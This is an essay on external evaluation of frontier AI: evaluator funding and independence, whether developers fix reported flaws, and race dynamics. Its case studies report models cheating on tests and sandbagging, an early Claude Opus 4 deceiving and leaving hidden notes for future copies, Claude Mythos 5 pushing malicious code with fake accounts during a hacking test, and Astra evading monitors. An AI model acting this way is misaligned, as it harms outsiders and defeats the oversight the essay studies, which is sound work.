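Developers give several reasons for limiting what evaluators do and see. One is that outside tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists ways a score can mislead. A model may find a shortcut to the expected answer, have met the questions in training, or refuse a task it could do. It may also deliberately do badly if it detects that it is being tested. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing. Cheating distorted METR's tests of GPT-5.4 and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.4, excluding the cheating cut the estimated length of task the model could complete from about 13 hours to about six.

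A model's test results also depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work, and on how much computing the evaluator can afford. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

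These are good reasons to distrust a careless test, but they mostly favour giving evaluators more support. An evaluator with a poor harness and a small budget tends to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI accepts this, and now advises evaluators on how to draw out a model's full abilities. It also gives them records of the model's reasoning when they need them. Apollo Research needed these records to interpret a test of GPT-5.5 in which the model had a motive to underperform. The model's answers showed little sign that it had underperformed, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

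OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. That makes sense, since many customers will use the model that way, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the design of the test.

Secrecy is the other main reason. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an outsider may need trade secrets or infrastructure that the company can't safely share to replicate a developer's tests exactly. It adds that this takes a lot of time and computing, and that few organisations can do the work securely. Charnock and colleagues agree that secrets could leak. An evaluator that can see a model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and one that works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. They think developers can manage most of this risk with measures that are routine elsewhere, such as temporary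 accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where inspectors read documents on site.

Evaluators also have to protect their test questions. They usually test closed models on the developer's servers, where the developer could record the questions and later train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully secret one. They also warn that a developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. To rule that out, evaluators need a reliable way to identify the version, such as an arbitrary serial number, which need not reveal anything about how the developer built the model.

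Trade secrets are a much better reason to withhold a detail from the public than from an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter auditing, accept that many of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential. They see this as a reason to have auditors, since the public can't check those facts itself.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR charges nothing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. This support is valuable because a larger budget can change a result considerably. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

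That arrangement may conflict with what evaluators were asking for. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A specialist non-profit can meet the last condition fairly easily, but a consulting firm that helps large companies deploy AI may find it much harder.

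*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per card. The same few outside evaluators worked across many developers, and some developers funded organisations that helped to evaluate them. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplied the money, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

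The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so a count based on them misses tests that developers chose not to mention and tests that outsiders ran after release. In the 68% figure, a quick automated check and a month of expert work each count as one evaluation. Concentrated funding means that several apparently separate evaluators could struggle if one funder withdrew. It does not prove bias, though, and may only mean that few donors care about the subject.

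*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion. It traces financial and staffing links between the Forum's twelve members, the AI industry, and charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has given heavily to AI safety). For example, one member's chief executive used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Such links are hard to avoid in a small field, where people often learn how frontier developers work by working for one. The paper's specific complaints about AEF-1 are harder to answer. AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, all of which a better-drafted rule could cover.

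In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that incentives may also push evaluators towards alarm. Frightening results about a model's capabilities attract press coverage and donors. They can suit the developer too, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that it is very capable. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. Leicht was writing when o1 was the main example, and he worried that people were getting used to alarming results followed by a normal release. Sceptics could later point out that evaluators had raised concerns about o1 and nothing had happened. He suggested that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from the evaluator or a neutral body, and that governments or civil society hire the evaluators.

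### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

All this suggests that dependence on a developer could distort results, but it isn't evidence that it does. The best direct test comes from pollution auditing. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly audit, and plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

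For the chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued with their existing audit arrangements, and the researchers independently measured pollution at plants in both groups.

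The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Many of the same firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old results. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

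The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt their findings, and that changing the incentives can largely fix this. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them all together. That limits its use for AI, where central funding alone would be much easier to arrange than the full set of changes. A non-profit evaluator that takes no fees avoids part of the incentive problem, but it still needs the developer's invitation. The Gujarat experiment offers little evidence about the effect of needing an invitation, because the law required the plants to admit an auditor.

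AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat audits in other ways too. Soot has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second technician could show that the first had lied. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model if one has a better harness. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, whereas perhaps only two or three organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone make a virus. And if Leicht is right, AI evaluators may sometimes have reason to exaggerate a danger, while the auditors in Gujarat had reason to hide one.

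The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Plants polluted less because honest reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, whereas honest reports on an AI model often go to its developer, which may do nothing.

Back-checks look like the easiest part to copy. A government institute could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, using the same harness and budget, without replacing the evaluator or finding many new ones. The developer would need to keep the tested version of the model available and prove that it was the same version.

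## What do developers do when an evaluator finds a problem?

Developers seldom announce that they have changed a model or a safeguard because an outsider found a fault in it. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such announcements and found one for only 25 of 179 significant findings (*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026). Developers may have fixed many more problems without saying so, and in some well-documented cases they acted on findings quickly. But in none of the four cases below did a developer hold back a finished model because an evaluator advised it to.

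### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The study drew 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers kept a finding only if it was adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

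Using the developers' own frameworks was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a finding about a risk it has promised to manage. Setting the criteria in advance also made it harder for the researchers to favour findings that developers had ignored.

To count as responding in the study, a company had to make a specific change proportionate to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this strict definition, 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%) had no response.

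The researchers also looked for effects on public policy. They found effects for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Few authorities could have taken binding action during the period. The European Commission, for instance, gained its enforcement powers only in the last month of the sample. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how regulators will use those powers.

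### Fixes that nobody can see

The Belfer Center study concludes that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. This doesn't show that developers ignored 86% of serious warnings, because they may have fixed some problems privately. The public record is consistent with developers having fixed anywhere from 14% to 100% of the problems. The figure is 14% if they privately fixed none of the 154 problems without a publicly verifiable fix, 57% if they fixed half of those, and 100% if they fixed them all.

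Developers probably do fix at least some problems privately. Suppose an evaluator reports a way around a company's safety filter in March. In April, the company retrains the filter on thousands of attacks, including that one, and announces that its new model is "more robust". The study would count this as no response, although the company had fixed the problem. OpenAI seems to work roughly like this. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says that it checks new models against all the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and that its testing programme includes outsiders, but it doesn't say who found which jailbreak.

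The companies' reporting habits also lower the count, because a company that doesn't name its evaluators is unlikely to credit them with a particular fix. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and some analyses suggest that the quality of reporting has declined over time.

The study also counts only fixes, but a developer can meet a duty to respond by explaining why it won't make one. Anthropic gave such an explanation in reply to the Amazon finding, but only the new classifier could count under the study's definition. Some of the 154 findings may have received a reasoned answer, so 86% is not the rate at which developers breached that duty.

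Some findings have no obvious fix. If an evaluator reports that a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the developer usually can't remove that ability without making the model a worse programmer. The developer can restrict who uses the model or add safeguards, but it may have done so before the evaluator published anything. The report would then lead to no new mitigation.

Timing and the choice of evaluator also matter. The study came out on 18 November, so developers had only a few months to respond publicly to findings from the summer of 2026. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes contracted "second-party" evaluators from independent third parties. A contractor testing an unreleased model has a contact at the company who expects a report. An academic who tests a public model and publishes a paper may have none, and the right team may never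 read the paper, which would still be a failure, but a different one from reading a warning and rejecting it.

Other weaknesses in the data could make developers look better than they are. The 25 responses are mitigations that companies documented, and a documented mitigation may not work. The study also can't include findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing adverse findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place. A developer with such a clause will presumably be most tempted to use it on the worst findings. Developers don't always insist on this control, however. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval.

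An undisclosed fix still protects the people who use the model, but it does very little to help outsiders judge the company, because they can't tell a developer that quietly repairs everything from one that repairs nothing. Developers have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a repaired filter could help people attack it. This justifies withholding how they fixed a flaw, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding whether they fixed it.

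### How to tell a private fix from no fix

The most direct test would be for an evaluator to repeat the original evaluation a month after reporting a flaw, and again on the developer's next major model. If the flaw disappeared within the month, the report probably contributed to the fix, but if it disappeared only with the next model, general progress might explain it.

Comparing reported flaws with unreported ones would make the test stronger. An evaluator couldn't responsibly conceal a serious flaw for an experiment, but during the retest it could look for new variants of the reported trick and check whether they also worked on the old version. If the developer had blocked only the reported trick, it had read the report and made a narrow patch. If it had blocked the variants too, it had either fixed the underlying weakness or improved its safeguards generally. If the trick and its variants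 all still worked, the developer hadn't fixed the problem.

Retesting has limits because the developer may no longer offer the old version and may have trained the new one on the evaluator's questions. Company records would help with both problems. For each finding, an evaluator with employee-like access could look up when the company received it, who dealt with it, what they decided and whether anyone checked the result. The evaluator could then publish totals, such as "40 findings received, 22 fixed, 11 rejected with reasons, 7 unanswered", without revealing anything useful to an attacker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, suggesting that evaluators recommend how long the developer should have to fix a problem and then assess whether it has done so adequately.

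Signatories of the Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office explanations about evaluators' input. The Office could use these explanations to compile similar totals, which it could publish while keeping the reports confidential.

The auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026 would also be well placed to count fixes if the companies gave them that job. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire them by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

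Until somebody collects such data, individual cases are the best evidence of what developers do with a finding.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave the clearest known advice against a release in 2025. It tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in situations where deception would help the model achieve a goal. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, publicly or internally. The model fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

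Anthropic published the advice in its system card in May 2025, when it released a later version of the model. It explained that the early version had followed harmful instructions far too readily, partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training data. Based on its own tests, Anthropic believed it had largely corrected the problem. It reported no retest of the final version by Apollo.

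Apollo advised against releasing a particular version, and Anthropic released a different one, so in a literal sense it complied. But Anthropic would probably have fixed the model without Apollo's advice. Its own testers had noticed similar problems in the same version, and a company would not normally release an early version with training data missing.

The missing retest matters more, because Apollo's public warning was about a model that customers couldn't use, and Apollo had published no result for the one they could. Anthropic may well have been right that the later version was safer, but the public had only Anthropic's evidence for that. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, which it could have left out and which led to some alarming headlines on launch day.

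The case also shows how hard it can be to attribute a fix to an external evaluation. Anthropic documented both the evaluator's finding and a fix, but presented the fix as the solution to a problem that its own staff had also found. A researcher using the Belfer definition would have to decide whether this linked the fix to the evaluation explicitly enough.

### Repairs prompted by government testers

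In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

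UK AISI tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. UK AISI kept testing as the safeguards changed so it could check the fixes.

Anthropic published a similar account in the same month. Government testers had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, and Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguards instead of only blocking that method. Restructuring was more work than a patch, but it was the better response if the same weakness would have allowed other attacks.

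Both accounts come from the companies, which had a strong incentive to publicise fixes that made them look responsive. But each company named the government body, described the problem in general terms and said what it had changed, which is more detail than is available for most findings. Neither disclosure seems to have helped attackers much, which makes it harder to argue that security requires silence about the other 154 findings.

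The testers in these cases could demonstrate a working attack, so the companies had little to dispute. It also helped that the companies could fix the problem without abandoning a product or, as far as their accounts show, missing a launch date.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the July incident

A finding about how a model tends to behave is harder to act on. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed a week later that AI agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

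In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and had deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

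UK AISI was partly at fault. It has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and it no longer gives models internet access by default. But Anthropic accepted that a model that attacks a stranger when it has the chance is also a problem for its developer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described changes to the company's containment and monitoring systems and new practices for third-party evaluators. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR.

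Anthropic made these changes in response to several incidents. On 30 July, it had reported that its models had broken into real systems in three earlier tests, after they were connected to the internet by mistake in an outside partner's test environment. The company can't easily say which changes it made because of UK AISI, and the study's attribution rule would be hard to apply here too.

Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in its models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that earlier system cards had described both faults, so it had already disclosed the weakness that UK AISI ran into and had released models that still had it. A developer can disclose a problem completely and accurately without fixing it, at least when nobody knows how.

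Both organisations published fuller investigations on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic did not dispute the seriousness of these findings, and in its own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

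Järviniemi and colleagues mainly recommend that other evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so recalling Mythos 5 alone would have left much of the problem in place.

UK AISI ran a retest of sorts by putting newer Claude models through the replayed scenario. The newer models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

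The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to hold developers to fixing a problem. An evaluator can retest a software flaw by checking whether the attack still works. But a model that behaves well while remarking that it is in a test may or may not behave as well outside one. Neither the developer nor the evaluator can currently be sure that the problem is fixed, even if both are trying to find out.

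Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find a problem before the reviewer, METR, had reported anything. While assembling records to share with METR in August, the company came across a set of tests that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these tests included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 records to roughly 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

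### OpenAI's "Critical" model

In the fourth case, the developer acted first. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, would reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Based on its own tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. In one test, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and turned them into a working attack.

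The rating requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

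These steps were expensive, but no evaluator had publicly asked for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards to the preliminary evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by another OpenAI agent. The two-week pause followed the attack.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, having decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for its framework to allow this. Its own results left some room for doubt. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This layer of protection therefore still failed about one time in twelve, though OpenAI has other layers behind it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning,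 and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. This matters because the release depended partly on monitoring. OpenAI replied that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

UK AISI published its results three months later. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, but UK AISI still thinks the result supports the Critical rating.

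OpenAI had no obvious fix to make in response. The result confirmed a rating the company had already given, and UK AISI had run the test with safeguards off, so it didn't show whether the safeguards work. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations, as potential victims, to reassess their resilience immediately. Testing the model on the same network with safeguards on would have been a much better check on OpenAI's decision to release it.

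If this result had come during the period the Belfer study covered, a researcher might have recorded it as a serious finding without a response, even though OpenAI had done more about the risk than developers did in most of the other cases. Counting only responses attributed to an evaluation misses developers that act early on their own evidence, so this method works better for flaws in safeguards than for measurements of what a model can do.

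### Which findings lead to action

Developers acted fastest on specific flaws that were easy to fix. CAISI showed OpenAI an attack that worked, and OpenAI blocked it in a day. Even when Anthropic restructured its safeguards, it changed only the systems around its models. Fixing the problems found in Mythos 5 required changing the model's character, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The visible improvement came in later models that Anthropic was going to build anyway.

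An external evaluator's finding alone did not prompt the expensive measures. OpenAI paused training after one of its agents attacked another company, and delayed Astra because of its own tests. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was the most expensive step any developer has taken over an outsider's finding, and it followed a government order.

This pattern fits the suspicion that developers heed evaluators only when doing so takes little effort, but it doesn't prove it. The flaws that were easy to fix were also the easiest to demonstrate and the hardest to dispute, so developers may have been responding to the quality of the evidence. They also choose which fixes to publicise, and probably prefer the quick ones.

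These four cases don't show whether a developer's response depends more on how clear a fault is or on how hard it is to fix. That would require a case in which an evaluator demonstrated a clear fault in a finished model, the repair would take months, and the evaluator advised the developer to delay release. Apollo's advice concerned an early version that Anthropic had reason to replace anyway. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent took a day to repair. Selected partners already had Mythos 5 when UK AISI reported on it, and the public already had Astra.

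## Why might competition make a developer less willing to follow an evaluation?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical study of how well tests can track what AI systems can do, warns that competition may stop companies from acting even on a reliable test result. In the simplest theory, a developer does better by releasing a flawed model, whatever its rival does. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and changing them can make competition reward caution.

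### Two developers, two flaws

Suppose two developers each have a finished model, and an evaluator has reported a flaw in each. Each developer can fix the flaw before shipping, or ship now. If both wait, they split the market and earn 50 each (the numbers are only illustrative). If only one ships now, it takes customers from the other and earns 70, but it should expect the flaw to cost it 15 in lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation, which leaves 55. The one that waits earns 30. If both ship now, they split the market again and each should expect to lose 15, which leaves 35.

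| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 50 (rival 50) | 30 (rival 55) |
| Developer ships | 55 (rival 30) | 35 (rival 35) |

If the rival waits, the developer earns 55 by shipping and 50 by waiting. If the rival ships, the developer earns 35 by shipping and 30 by waiting. Each company earns 5 more by shipping, whatever the other does, so both ship and earn 35, though both would prefer that both wait and earn 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if both companies accept the evaluator's finding in full and account for what the flaw will cost them.

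Shipping brings in 20 more in sales than waiting, whatever the rival does, but the flaw creates an expected loss of 15, so the net gain is 5. Waiting becomes the better choice if the extra sales fall below 15 or the expected loss rises above 20.

The loss of 15 also covers only the developer's own losses. If the flaw helps a criminal shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on people whose losses aren't in the table, so a developer with no rivals might still release the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Ending the contest would not remove the pressure from the first two.

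### What a penalty has to do

Suppose a regulator fines developers that ship with a flaw an evaluator has reported. An expected penalty above 5 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. But if the regulator fines only one case in five, the fine must exceed 25 to have this effect, which is half of what each developer would earn if both waited.

The fine can be smaller if getting caught also brings other losses. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game between an AI company and an auditor who checks whether the company has removed people's data from a model as the law requires. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and also has to remove the data properly, which makes the model less useful. Similarly, if either of our two developers must also make a late repair costing 10 when caught, the fine only has to exceed 15.

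Raising the fine may not reduce violations if the auditor decides how often to check. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 2, catching an offender is worth 10 to it, and every audit of an offender leads to a fine. The auditor will check only if it expects at least one developer in five to be breaking the rule. With a fine of 25, the auditor ends up checking one release in five, and developers break the rule one time in five. If the fine doubles to 50, checking one release in ten is enough to deter developers, so the auditor checks half as often and the violation rate stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies a similar game between an AI system and its auditor, calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers dispute how well it holds when the game is repeated or has more players. A law that set how many releases the auditor must check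 would avoid the problem.

How auditors are paid also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examined a proposal for governments to set safety targets and for AI companies to hire private regulators to show that the companies meet them. If regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely regulators are watching, and regulators have little reason to invent better tests. Bova and colleagues favour rewarding vigilance itself.

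If a rule binds only one of the two developers, that developer waits and earns 30, while its rival ships and earns 55. The bound developer would have earned 35 with no rule, so it has good reason to complain. The public benefits somewhat because one flawed model goes on sale instead of two, but that model now has 70% of the market.

A weak rule might even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use, where the two share the revenue. It proves that a low minimum standard can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard, presumably because one company does less when it knows the law will require the other to do more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) represents competition between the companies that use the model more fully and does not find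 this effect. Backfiring therefore seems worth checking for when drafting a rule, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to oppose rules in general.

### Racing to the precipice

Besides shipping or waiting, real developers can follow some of an evaluator's advice, or nearly all of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) allowed for this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which set out what became a standard theory of AI races.

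In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

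Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing.

Some of the results are what one would expect. Teams take fewer risks when enmity is lower, and when μ is higher, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. The effects of information are more surprising. With an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

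| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't tell whether lowering their safety level would change who wins, so they have less reason to do it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With the same enmity, a leader that was ahead by 1 or more would take no risk.

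One exception is a race between two teams with enmity and μ both at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. More teams usually make disaster more likely, but not if teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The result on information seems to count against publishing capability evaluations. If an evaluator reports that two unreleased models are almost equally capable, each developer learns that saving a little time could decide the race. A report that one developer is far ahead should have the opposite effect. But the theory concerns capability, so it gives no reason to withhold findings about a broken safeguard. The concern also matters less after release, when rivals can test a model themselves.

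The case for secrecy weakens further if luck can affect who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assumed that a larger lead gives a better chance of winning, and studied two states competing for a dangerous military technology. They found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. In the case they plot, private information becomes safer when a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning.

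Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate public count might have prevented some of this rush. AI developers usually share a market, and a company that falls slightly behind doesn't lose all its customers, which favours publication. Developers would behave more as Armstrong and colleagues feared if they expected the first company to reach some milestone to win everything.

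*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a theory in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

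*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly tests these theories with human players. It reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did, and that those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the game was short. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

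### When a disaster would hurt both

In the two-developer example, each developer bears the loss from its own flaw. Suppose instead that a flaw in either model could cause an accident so serious that governments shut down the whole industry. Each developer then expects to lose 25 if either ships, and a second flawed model adds nothing to the risk. A developer that ships alone gets 45, and the one that waits gets 5. Each gets 25 if both ship and still gets 50 if both wait.

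Waiting is now better if the rival waits (50 against 45), but shipping is better if the rival ships (25 against 5). The developers no longer have a reason to exploit each other's caution, but with these numbers, each should wait only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to wait.

Who bears the loss therefore matters as much as its size. If only the developer responsible for a flaw bore the loss of 25, it would do better to wait whatever its rival did. When either developer's flaw harms both, a developer that is sure its rival will ship can't avoid the loss by waiting, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about races with a large prize for coming first, and argues that companies may race as if the risk did not exist.

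That gloomy result is less convincing if one company's restraint can lead the other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, competing firms go further than a single firm would, but the race ends at a definite point because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Finding out sooner doesn't always help, though, because each firm then also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

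*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. In the model, firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even if no government requires it. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be self-sustaining. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

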